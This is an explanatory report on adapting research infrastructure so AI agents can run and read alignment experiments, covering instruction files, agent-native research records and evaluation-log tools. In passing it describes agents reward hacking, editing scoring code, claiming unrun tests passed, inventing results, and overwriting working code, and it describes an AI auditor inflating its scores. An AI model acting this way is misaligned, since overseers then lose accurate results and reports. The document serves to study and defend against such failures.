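# Adapting research infrastructure so that AI agents can run and read alignment experiments

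## Background: how alignment experiments are run, recorded and read

Alignment researchers test whether AI systems do what people intend, and look for ways to make them do so. Most of the systems they study today are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies, computer code and plans. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model in a particular way, put it in a situation where it could mislead or disobey someone, and measure what it does.

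AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which nine copies of the company's Claude model spent five days on one alignment problem. Such agents propose, run and analyse experiments with little human direction. They usually start from code, result files and notes that people wrote for their own use, so the files leave out a lot that those people already knew.

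### Agents and what they can see

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". These tools include a command line, a code editor and web search. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes or someone stops it. Researchers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach or change, so that a mistaken command cannot wipe the team's data.

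An agent can only take into account what fits in its context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. The window has to hold instructions, opened files, tool outputs and the agent's own earlier messages. Anthropic notes that models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills, so a larger window helps less than its size suggests. A new session starts with an empty window, and the agent has only its general training and whatever files and instructions people give it. It has to rediscover decisions, conventions and dead ends from earlier sessions unless somebody stored them, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, an account of an OpenAI project in which agents wrote all the code, makes the stronger claim that, for an agent, knowledge in chat threads or people's heads "effectively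 doesn't exist".

A new employee is in much the same position on the first day, as Lopopolo notes, but can ask colleagues and remember the answers the next day. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said of undocumented design choices that "the model has no way to ask". Some teams in the same interviews set their agents to pause and ask a person, but this only works when the agent notices that something is missing.

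### One experiment in five steps

Suppose a team has a chat model that abandons correct answers too easily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which *FIGS* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's mistake or offering unwarranted praise. The team fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples, here 2,000 conversations in which the assistant politely keeps to a correct answer. The team then tests whether the model still gives in when a user insists on something false. This experiment is invented, but it closely resembles published ones such as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, partly on questions that rest on a false premise. The work has five steps: specify, run, record, read, and combine with other results.

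The experiment begins with a specification, a written statement of what the experiment should find out, what it permits and how the team will judge success. This one lists the two versions of the model, the questions and the form of the pressure. In each conversation, a user asks a factual question, gets an answer, and then claims to be sure of a particular wrong one. The specification also defines the score, called the caving rate, as the number of conversations in which the model starts with the right answer and ends with the user's wrong one, divided by the number in which it starts with the right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls nearly the same measure "regressive sycophancy" and distinguishes it from "progressive" sycophancy, a switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

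Small choices in such a definition change the result. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed models for three turns and counted the conversations that ended with the model on the user's side. Counting a concession at any turn raised the rate from 13.2% to 16.5%. In an example from *FIGS*, a user's peers have just mocked them for believing in a flat earth. The user may deserve some sympathy, but a scoring rule that counts every kind word as caving would penalize the model for offering it. Teams tend to settle such points in conversation without writing them down. Everyone on the project may know that an apology alone does not count as caving, but an agent that opens the folder finds only a column headed "caved" and has to guess how it was scored.

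The team also writes 800 questions. Together with their scoring rule, these form a small benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which researchers can compare models or methods. The team uses 400 questions to try out different training sets and keeps the other 400 as a held-out test, data withheld from whoever develops a method, to check that gains are real. This check matters because of hill-climbing, which means trying many variations and keeping those that raise a score. After twenty variations, the winner may have scored highest because of quirks in the 400 questions used to pick it. A held-out test guards against this only as long as nobody uses it to choose between variations. If a colleague once looked at the held-out scores to decide between two training sets, the test is weaker than it appears, and the colleague's memory may be the only evidence that this happened.

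Then the team runs the experiment. A run is one execution with fixed code, settings and random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The repository, the versioned folder that holds a project's code, settings and documentation, contains most of what a run needs, but often not all of it. In this case the settings file limits replies to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For the run whose results the team uses, a team member typed a higher limit at the command line without updating the file. Another setting that can be missing from the repository is whether the model reasons at length before it replies. This setting can decide the outcome. In the two models that Yang and colleagues ran both ways, maximum reasoning removed all concessions on hard logic puzzles.

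Part of the set-up may also be outside the team's control. Lyu and colleagues describe systems that got better or worse when the company supplying the underlying model updated it, even though the systems' builders had changed nothing. A researcher who was there remembers that scores jumped in the week of an update, but an agent that arrives later sees only two runs with identical settings and different results.

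Each run produces a log of its settings, inputs, outputs, scores and errors. The transcript is the part of the log that holds a model's messages, reasoning and tool calls in order. The scores here come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. For each conversation, the judge receives the question, the right answer, the user's wrong answer and the model's replies, then labels the conversation as kept, caved or other. Judges can label far more replies than people have time to read, but they make mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore used two judges from different companies and checked them against three human annotators. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* avoids using a judge by making the model pick from fixed answers at every turn.

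In the first run, a 100-token limit cuts off many replies after an opening apology, before the model has named an answer. The judge labels these replies "other", and the fine-tuned model's caving rate comes out at 4%. Someone reads a few transcripts, notices the unfinished sentences, raises the limit and repeats the run. The folder now contains the faulty log, named "results_final", and the good one, named "results_rerun". The explanation is in a chat thread. Somebody has also hidden the bad run on the dashboard, the web page where the team charts its runs, but this changes nothing in the folder.

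In the good log, the model answered 320 of the 400 held-out questions correctly before fine-tuning and then gave up 96 of those answers, a caving rate of 96/320, or 30%. After fine-tuning, it answered 300 correctly and gave up 36, or 12%. The training seems to have worked, although correct first answers fell from 80% to 75%. Dividing by all 400 questions would give 24% and 9%, which are correct for a different metric, the share of all questions on which the model gave up a correct answer.

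An agent writing up this experiment finds two logs, one of them labelled final. If it reports the 4% from the faulty run, it commits a misattribution, which means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. This can be harder to catch than an invented figure, because anyone who searches the logs for 4% will find it. The usual remedy is provenance, a traceable link from a reported result to the run that produced it. Here the link would lead to a real run, but the reader would still need some other way to learn that the run was faulty. Lopopolo ran into a similar problem with written guidance, where agents could not tell old rules from current ones.

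An early training set in the folder could also mislead an agent. It taught the model never to change an answer, which brought the caving rate down to 3%, the lowest anyone had seen. But the model also kept its wrong answers when users corrected it, so the team dropped the idea at a meeting. The training set and its excellent score are still in the repository, so an agent new to the project has every reason to try it again. Sehgal (2026), in *Stratum*, lists retrying failed approaches among the regular problems of coding agents without memory. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends that the agent keep a progress file recording which approaches failed and why. A more capable model would not solve this by itself, because when a team's decision appears nowhere in the files, the agent faces "an information gap, not a reasoning gap" (*Verifying Coordination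 in Parallel Coding Agents*, 2026).

If an agent had arrived at the stubborn model while hill-climbing on the caving rate, researchers would call it reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A cruder hack would be to train the model to open with "I am not certain" whenever a question is difficult, so that the calculation excludes the conversations in which it might cave. The held-out questions don't expose either hack, because both halves of the data are scored with the same flawed rule. Somebody has to read transcripts or add a second measure, such as how often the model accepts a valid correction.

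A caving rate of 12% is weak evidence about whether a model is safe to release. The last step is to combine it with other results, perhaps from tests of whether the model lies about its own work or from examinations of its internal workings. This produces an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe. How much each result adds depends on what the experiments have in common. If the same judge graded the sycophancy test and the honesty test, a blind spot in the judge affects both, and two reassuring results may be little better than one. People on the team know who reused whose judge and which colleague never trusted the honesty test, but an agent that reads only the two finished write-ups may not learn either fact.

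### Outcome-gradable and hard-to-supervise tasks

Agents can do some parts of this work much more easily than others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a task outcome-gradable if an agreed score can measure its success. One example is finding a training method that lowers the caving rate on held-out questions without lowering the share of correct first answers. An agent can propose a method, run it, check the results and try again, hundreds of times if the computing budget allows.

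Judging from the 12% whether a more capable successor would deceive its users if it had something to gain is a hard-to-supervise task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines such tasks as those that have no clear success criterion and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely put a powerful and possibly misaligned system where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they measure proxies, such as caving rates, and then have to judge how relevant the proxies are.

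A task can be easy to supervise even without a clear criterion. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, to use an example from Bowkis and colleagues, even if they cannot write down the rule they apply. Supervision becomes hard when the people who check an answer tend to err in the same direction. Adding reviewers then helps little, and an agent that learns from their approval will learn their errors too.

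Many experiments contain both kinds of task. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even work that looks mechanical involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing metrics and benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that it is easy to imagine agents automating the rest but not this part. Anthropic suggests that agents might discover training methods on problems with a clear score, and that researchers could then use those methods to train agents for "fuzzier" problems. Bowkis and colleagues object that if nobody can evaluate the harder task, nobody can directly measure whether the skill has transferred.

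### Why laboratories want to delegate

Wen and colleagues have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, and time that researchers spend on well-specified problems is time they can't spend on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. AI models already help build their successors, which speeds up capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that safety work can keep pace. The same trend makes this automation possible. Cotton-Barratt argues that an agent needs very similar abilities for alignment experiments and for capability research, and therefore sees no need for a special effort to automate the experiments.

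Whether delegation is a good idea also depends on whether agents can do the work and report it reliably when the files they start from leave so much out. It depends too on whether safety research still gains from their help after accounting for the time people spend checking it.

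## Repositories and papers rewritten for AI agents

The simplest way to give an agent information missing from a project's files is to write it in a file the agent will read. Many software projects now keep an instruction file for this, an ordinary text file in the repository's main folder, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code load it into the context window at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) dates the formal version of the format to August 2025 and cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that already include such a file.

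In April 2026, researchers proposed replacing the research paper with a structured folder that agents can search and run.

### What an instruction file contains

An AGENTS.md file has no required sections. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) suggests asking whether each line would change what the agent does. An agent can see that a project uses Python, but it may not realize that the obvious command is wrong. For example, the software project Kubo tells agents to use its own build command because the standard one omits settings that the program needs. "Run the tests" is a weak instruction because the agent still has to work out which tests to run and from which folder.

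An experiment repository needs some further rules, about measurement and results. The team in the invented sycophancy experiment could have written a file like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

The caving rate is the fraction of conversations starting with the right answer that end on the user's wrong answer. An apology alone does not count as caving.

Run:      python run_eval.py --split dev --max-tokens 600 --seed 1
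Locked:   score.py, judge_prompt.txt, questions/
Held-out: a person runs these questions, once, at the end.

Results:  runs/<run_id>/results.json  (settings, code version, scores)
Notes:    notes/<run_id>.md           (interpretation only)

Faulty:   results_final. A 100-token limit cut off the replies.
          Use results_rerun.
```

With this file, an agent no longer has to guess how the team scored the "caved" column or which of the two logs to trust.

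Real research repositories have similar rules. cybertronai's *Agent Infrastructure* describes a repository of machine-learning experiments in which agents sometimes edited the code that measures results. An agent can do this without trying to cheat, by fixing an error that comes up during scoring and changing the score in the process. A small program now runs before every edit and blocks changes to four measurement files. The code that runs the experiments is not locked, because people have to change it whenever they add a method. Only a written rule and human review protect it.

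The same repository separates results from interpretation. An agent first saves the raw scores with the random seed, all settings, the software versions and the exact version of the code. It then writes its hypothesis and analysis in a separate document, so anyone can check the scores without accepting the agent's interpretation.

When agents work through many variations alone, the file may also have to define the whole procedure. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex on a task with recordings of Quran recitation, and both follow the same file, PROGRAM.md. The agent tries one idea per experiment, saves the code before testing it, and adds a row to a log whether or not it keeps the change. It keeps a change only if the score improves, and stops when the budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without improvement. The scoring code and PROGRAM.md are read-only.

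Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-made model tests, has an *AGENTS.md* file with a rule for handling gaps in the instructions. An agent repairing a test works through a checklist and rates how confident it is that it understands each item. If its confidence is medium, it writes its questions in a file called UNCERTAINTIES.md and does its best. If its confidence is low, it writes down the questions and skips the item. This partly makes up for an agent having nobody to ask when it works alone.

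### Documentation for safety packages

Experiments also depend on packages, collections of reusable code that other people maintain, and in 2025 these were a particular weakness of safety research. Packages for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, often had no reference documentation for their functions, or had it in a form that the coding tool Cursor could not index for its agents. Models' training data also contained far less code that uses these packages than code that uses popular ones. Agents made small errors with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning package, such as using an option that some versions lack, but they often misunderstood how the specialised packages worked as a whole. They kept having trouble with NNsight, which lets researchers read and change a model's internal states, even when they had working examples.

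Several of these packages have since added instructions for AI agents. NNsight has a 1,933-line guide, *llms.md*. TransformerLens, another interpretability package, has an *AGENTS.md* file with exact commands for installing, testing and formatting the code. Some of its rules look like responses to things agents tend to do. They forbid agents from reporting that tests passed without running them, dismissing a failing test as an old problem, or attributing a numerical difference to rounding without evidence.

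The user guide for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's general framework for testing language models, is now available as a single text file for models to read. Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with the institute, has a tool that automatically generates a machine-readable index of a documentation site. The *Agentic Interpretability Guide* for mlxterp, a newer interpretability package, presents the package as a toolkit that agents can operate by themselves, including in experiment loops that run overnight.

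The 2025 complaint no longer holds for some of the main packages. Measuring how much better agents now use them would take a benchmark of safety tasks run with and without the new guides. The controlled evidence comes from ordinary software.

### Whether instruction files help

Three studies from 2026 compared agents with and without instruction files. In each, the researchers mostly took changes that developers had already made to real projects, restored the code to its earlier state, and asked agents to make the changes again.

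Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of instruction files. They used 300 tasks from 11 popular projects without instruction files, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written them. Four agents attempted the tasks with no file, with a file generated by a language model and, where one existed, with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. On the 138 tasks, the average success rate was 59.6% without a file, 57.8% with a generated file and 62.0% with the developers' file. Only the difference between the generated and the developers' files was statistically significant. Generated files raised costs by 20% on the first set of tasks and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

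The agents' transcripts help explain this. Agents followed many of the instructions. For example, when the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money but seldom changed the outcome. Many of the instruction files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant code sooner.

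Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that an agent finished sooner and wrote less when it had an AGENTS.md file. They ran Codex on 124 small code changes from ten repositories, each with and without the developers' file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 28.6%, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.6%. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

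The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because time, output and cost are different measures. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median total number of tokens hardly changed. Some disagreement remains, because Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, and its average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, although with wide margins of error. Two of Lulla and colleagues' choices could partly explain the difference. They limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines, and they chose files that described both the project's structure and its conventions.

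In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories. The agents received no context file, the full file, or a set of topic pages they could open when needed. Over 288 runs, Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its tasks in the three conditions, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. This fits the null result of Gloaguen and colleagues, but 17 tasks are too few to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that the design would detect a difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

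Khatri also looked at runs that failed only a few tests. The agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that no line in the file would have prevented. One project's file did have a useful line, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its total time fell by about a quarter. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance, but the mechanism is plausible.

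Such studies may disagree because a file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these borderline tasks differ between agents. Khatri found that, of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent and not for the other. Two studies with different agents could therefore reach different conclusions from the same tasks.

The cost results probably carry over well to alignment experiments, since reading and testing cost money in any repository. The correctness results are weaker evidence, because the studies checked whether code passed tests, and the agents mostly failed for lack of skill. An agent that reports the 4% caving rate from the faulty run could have written perfect code. Its mistake comes from missing a fact that an instruction file can supply. Generated files also helped when Gloaguen and colleagues removed all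 other documentation from the repositories, raising success by 2.7% on average. A research folder with hardly any notes is closer to that condition than a well-documented software project is.

### Ignored rules and outdated ones

A fact or rule in the file helps only if the agent acts on it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked real code changes against projects' written instructions and found that agents followed the instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others almost never.

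The wording of an instruction also affects how often agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), from researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, tested one simple rule written in four styles. The rule required a particular comment in every function the agent added or changed, so a script could check compliance. Across 86 tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied between 64% and 78% of the time, depending on the style, and Claude Sonnet 5 between 17% and 72%.

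These rates are too low for a rule such as "never edit the scoring code", which software can enforce better than prose can. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites earlier work on a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt. Definitions and warnings are harder to enforce this way, because no simple program can check whether an agent has understood, for example, that an apology doesn't count as caving.

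Agents can also follow an instruction file that is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another, as happens when a team changes its code without updating the file. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex went further and changed the working code to fit the outdated file. After 17 of these 20 rewrites, the project no longer passed its own tests.

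Xu and Wu attribute this to models receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text on a web page cannot take control of an agent. Adding a sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

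That sentence suits ordinary software, where it is reasonable to trust code that passes its tests, but it could do harm in an experiment repository. The sycophancy team's settings file still limits replies to 100 tokens, and an agent that trusted it over the written instructions would repeat the faulty run. In an experiment repository the specification should usually take priority, so somebody has to keep it up to date. Few teams seem to do this. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction and configuration files for AI tools had never changed after the day they were added.

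### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

An instruction file also has little room for history. It can flag one faulty log, but a long project may have hundreds of runs and dozens of abandoned ideas, and the finished paper describes few of them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the history along with the result. Its Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA) is a folder with a fixed structure that replaces the paper as the main record of the research. An agent can produce a readable paper from it on request.

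Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary papers lose two kinds of information. The first is the detail a reader would need to repeat the work, which papers leave out because authors write only enough to convince a reviewer. They measured this loss with PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for a faithful replication. For requirements about writing code, the share was 37.3%. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, made up about a quarter of all gaps. These figures cover only the papers' text. Fifteen of the 23 papers also have public code, which fills some of the gaps.

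Papers also leave out failed attempts. In 24,008 runs by 21 models on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from the AI evaluation organisation METR, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents without a record of earlier failures have to rediscover which approaches fail. That is plausible, but a run can also fail because of a programming error or a weak model, so we can't tell from these figures how much a better record would have saved.

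An ARA has four layers, each in its own folder, and a short index file from which an agent can judge whether the rest is relevant:

- The reasoning layer holds the problem, the method, the claims and the plan of experiments.
- The code layer holds the programs, the software environment and every setting, with the reason for choosing it.
- The exploration layer is a tree of questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends.
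- The evidence layer holds the raw outputs: tables of exact results and logs.

Links run between the layers. Every claim names the experiments that support it, and every experiment leads to its raw results. Each claim must also state what would prove it false. For the sycophancy experiment, one claim and one dead end might look like this, in slightly simplified form:

```
CLAIM C01
Statement:    Fine-tuning on 2,000 conversations lowers the caving
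              rate on held-out questions from 30% to 12%.
Status:       supported
False if:     a repeat with a new seed shows no clear drop
Proof:        experiment E03 -> evidence/results_rerun.json
Origin:       user

DEAD END D02
Hypothesis:   Training the model never to change an answer
              lowers the caving rate.
Result:       3% -> evidence/never_change.json
What failed:  The model also kept wrong answers when corrected.
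Lesson:       Also measure how often it accepts a valid correction.
Origin:       user
```

An agent that finds the excellent 3% score now finds, next to it, the reason for abandoning the idea. The claim links to the correct log, although the format would also have allowed a link to the faulty one.

Because the evidence has its own folder, a team can also withhold it from an agent that is checking a claim. The agent then receives the code and the description of the experiment without the reported numbers, so it cannot copy the expected answer.

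### How an ARA comes about

Few researchers would fill in such forms by hand, so Liu and colleagues provide the Live Research Manager, a set of written instructions for an ordinary coding agent. Researchers who work with agents already discuss most of their decisions in writing, and the tool relies on this. At the end of each session, the agent picks out events such as a decision, an experiment or an abandoned approach from the conversation, code changes and results. It files each event in the right layer and sets aside observations that it can't classify without more evidence. The next session starts from these records.

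A label on every entry shows whether the user stated it, the AI suggested it, the AI carried it out, or the user revised it. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher explicitly confirms it.

A second tool, the ARA Compiler, converts existing papers into organized folders, using whatever else is available, such as code, experts' checklists or logs of earlier runs. An agent first extracts the content, then writes the claims and plan, then the code and settings, and finally reconstructs the tree of attempts. An automatic check looks for missing fields and broken links, and the agent corrects them, usually within three rounds. The Compiler cannot recover what nobody wrote down, so a folder made from a paper alone has the same gaps as the paper.

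### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents could find information in an ARA, repeat experiments from it, and improve on the original result. All three tests used ARAs compiled from existing material, so they did not measure how accurate a record the Live Research Manager keeps during real work.

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about the 23 PaperBench papers and the seven RE-Bench tasks, using either the ARA or the ordinary material (the paper and any public code). RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a language model wrote one for each task from its official solution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. Accuracy was 93.7% with the ARAs and 72.4% with the ordinary material.

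Much of that gap comes from extra information in the ARAs. The Compiler had also received PaperBench's expert checklists and the logs of earlier RE-Bench runs, which the other agents did not have. On questions about failed attempts, accuracy was 81.4% with the ARAs and 15.7% without, but an agent can hardly answer those from a document that omits the failures. The fairest comparison of the formats uses questions that could be answered from the published PaperBench papers. On those, accuracy was 96.7% with the ARAs and 89.8% without, a useful but much smaller gain.

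In the second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers with public code. The 150 tasks contained 1,743 requirements, and hard tasks counted three times as much as easy ones. Some agents had only the ARA, and others had the paper and its code. A judge that was not told which materials each agent used gave the ARA agents 64.4% and the others 57.4%. The ARA agents did better on eight papers, worse on two and tied on five, and their lead was largest on hard tasks. The expert checklists again gave the ARA agents an advantage, because the checklists were used both to build the ARAs and in PaperBench's scoring. Agents invented results in one ARA run and in two runs with the paper and code.

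The third test is the most relevant to alignment research, which usually aims to improve on earlier work. Agents had up to eight hours and $50 to beat the official solution to each of five RE-Bench tasks. All the agents started with the same code. Some also had the written paper, while others had an ARA with the failures and partial successes of earlier runs. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution, so no agent could copy a winning answer.

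The agent with the ARA made its first useful move sooner on all five tasks. On one, which involved getting a language model to write Rust programs, it found a good approach after nine minutes. The other agent spent more than six hours on variations of the prompt before it noticed the same approach. On another task, the ARA listed one idea as a dead end. The agent without the ARA tried that idea after 19 minutes, saw it fail, and tried it again more than five hours later.

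The early lead lasted on three tasks and disappeared on two. In one of those two, the agents had to speed up a program that computes running totals on a graphics chip. The agent with the ARA stayed with a design that the record recommended. The other agent, without those recommendations, kept redesigning and after 48 minutes thought of compressing the input, which the record did not contain. In the second, the agents had to build a language model from a restricted set of operations. The agent with the ARA worked through the alternatives in the record, while the other spent the full eight hours refining a single design.

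When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the ARA won both. They suggest that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent would not have found by itself. A stronger agent may find better ideas alone and lose time on the ones in the record. The published trajectories show only one attempt by each agent on each task, so some of the results may be due to luck, but the explanation is reasonable. Liu and colleagues also propose recording which kind of model made each attempt, since an approach may have failed because the earlier model was too weak to carry it out. A team running several agents, as in Anthropic's nine-agent experiment with its shared forum of findings, could also hide part of the record from some of them to help keep them from all following the same ideas.

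### Whether people can still check the record

One objection to the ARA is that the record is an AI summary. An agent decides which parts of a conversation mattered, what counted as a failure and what the lesson was. If it gets this wrong, later agents start from the mistake. Liu and colleagues can reply that the raw results stay in the folder, and that a person must confirm the AI's suggestions. They also built an AI auditor that looks for weak or unsupported claims, and tested it by planting five errors in each of 23 ARAs. It found 95 of the 115 errors, including every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every claim that contradicted a recorded dead end.

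These safeguards catch some mistakes better than others. The planted errors were visible inside the ARA, as contradictions, missing parts or exaggerated claims. The auditor cannot detect a meeting that nobody recorded or a plausible lesson that the results do not support. It also scored too generously, and in 17 of the 23 cases it rounded its overall score up just far enough to pass the ARA. Human confirmation could catch more, but only if researchers read dozens of entries closely enough to disagree with them. That takes considerable effort, and the Live Research Manager is meant to require no extra effort from researchers.

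The format also strips hedges and qualifications from entries to save space, though a sentence like "we think the judge was probably too lenient here" may be the most important one in a safety result. The agent that keeps the record may be the kind of system whose honesty the experiment is testing. At a minimum, such experiments need raw logs that the agent cannot edit.

The other objection is that records made for agents may become unreadable to people, which would weaken human oversight. Liu and colleagues answer that an agent can turn an ARA into a paper, slides or a conversation, adapted to the reader. The files are also plain text, so anyone can open them. These answers address convenience better than oversight, because a reader who relies on the generated version is trusting a second AI summary on top of the first, and two readers may receive different accounts of the same experiment.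 *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes agent-native records in its plans for automated science and also lists opacity among the current limitations of AI scientists.

Some software projects avoid the problem by keeping one set of documents for everybody. *Agentic Coding*, the policy of the open-source project OpenStack, advises against rules that only agents see. It puts rules in the documentation that people read or in automatic checks, and uses AGENTS.md mainly to point to them. An alignment team could do the same with the parts of an ARA that matter most for oversight. People could write and read the claims, the reasons for abandoning an idea and the known faults of each run themselves, since these are short, while agents search the thousands of pages of raw output. All the readers in the question-answering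 test were AI agents, so it is still unknown whether people would spot a mistaken claim more easily in an ARA than in an ordinary paper.

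## Evaluation logs and the AI tools that read them

Most of the raw output in an alignment project comes from tests of models, and there is soon more of it than a team can read, so researchers have language models read the logs too. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open framework for running such tests, is a useful example because other evaluators have built their tools on it, including METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

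### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect writes a log for every test it runs, including tests that crash. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the documentation of the format, lists about a dozen fields. For the good run of the invented sycophancy experiment, the main ones might look like this in simplified form:

```
status    success
eval      task: caving_rate   model: chat-tuned-v2   created: 2026-03-14
plan      max_tokens: 600   seed: 1
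results   caving_rate: 0.12   first_answer_correct: 0.75
stats     input and output tokens used
error     none
tags      checked
samples   400 conversations, each with its messages, tool calls,
          right answer, score and any error
```

Inspect would have recorded the token limit a team member typed at the command line, because its logs store the settings a run actually used. An agent comparing the two logs would find a limit of 100 in one and 600 in the other. It could also export the settings from either log and use them to repeat that run.

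The faulty log would also have the status "success", because this field only shows that the run finished. Somebody still has to mark the run as bad. Inspect lets them add a tag such as "faulty" or correct a score, and it records the original value, who made the change, and why. The warning stays with the log, where an agent will find it.

A log can still leave out something important. It names the model but doesn't show whether the supplier has updated it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents across nine benchmarks, found that such updates can happen without notice. Only the dates of the logs give a hint. Logs can also be wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that releases in October 2026 fixed a fault that altered logged messages when an agent later edited them, and another that made a cut-off log look empty. Updating Inspect does not repair messages that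 an older version already altered.

### Why a file suits an agent better than a dashboard

A dashboard reduces each run to a few points on a chart. A person can immediately spot an odd curve, but an agent has to work from a screenshot or whatever numbers the page exposes, and it often can't get from those to the conversations that produced them. Console output, the text a program prints while it runs, has more detail, but it mixes scores with progress messages and warnings, and a long run's output can fill the agent's context window.

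In an Inspect log, every value has a fixed name and place, so an agent can write a short program that lists the token limits of fifty runs and finds the one that differs, without reading the rest of the logs. An agent can also read a log in stages, which helps because a full log can take up several gigabytes. It first reads the header, which holds the settings and overall scores. It then reads short summaries of all the samples, Inspect's term for individual test items, with their scores and errors, and opens only the samples it needs. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn many logs into one table, with a row for each run, sample, message or event.

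The agent needs information about these functions because Inspect's default log format is binary, and opening the file as ordinary text yields nothing usable. The UK AI Security Institute points users of coding agents to a plug-in with instructions for monitoring tests and reading logs efficiently.

### How AI readers question a transcript

Meridian Labs and the institute built Inspect Scout to search transcripts for particular behaviours or faults. It runs scanners, small programs that each take a transcript and return a result. Some scanners only look for keywords, while others ask a language model a question, such as whether the assistant refused the user's request. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that Scout numbers the messages, inserts the transcript into a prompt and adds the question. The model has to explain its answer, cite messages by number, and finish with a yes or no, a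 number or a label. Scout turns the cited numbers into links, so a person can go straight to the evidence.

By default, Scout leaves out system messages, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. This saves space, but a reader checking whether an agent broke its instructions may never see them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a reader looking for reward hacking needs the full instructions.

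Scout first appeared in December 2025 and has changed quickly. It now accepts transcripts from Claude Code and several monitoring services as well as Inspect. METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for reward hacking, broken test environments and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

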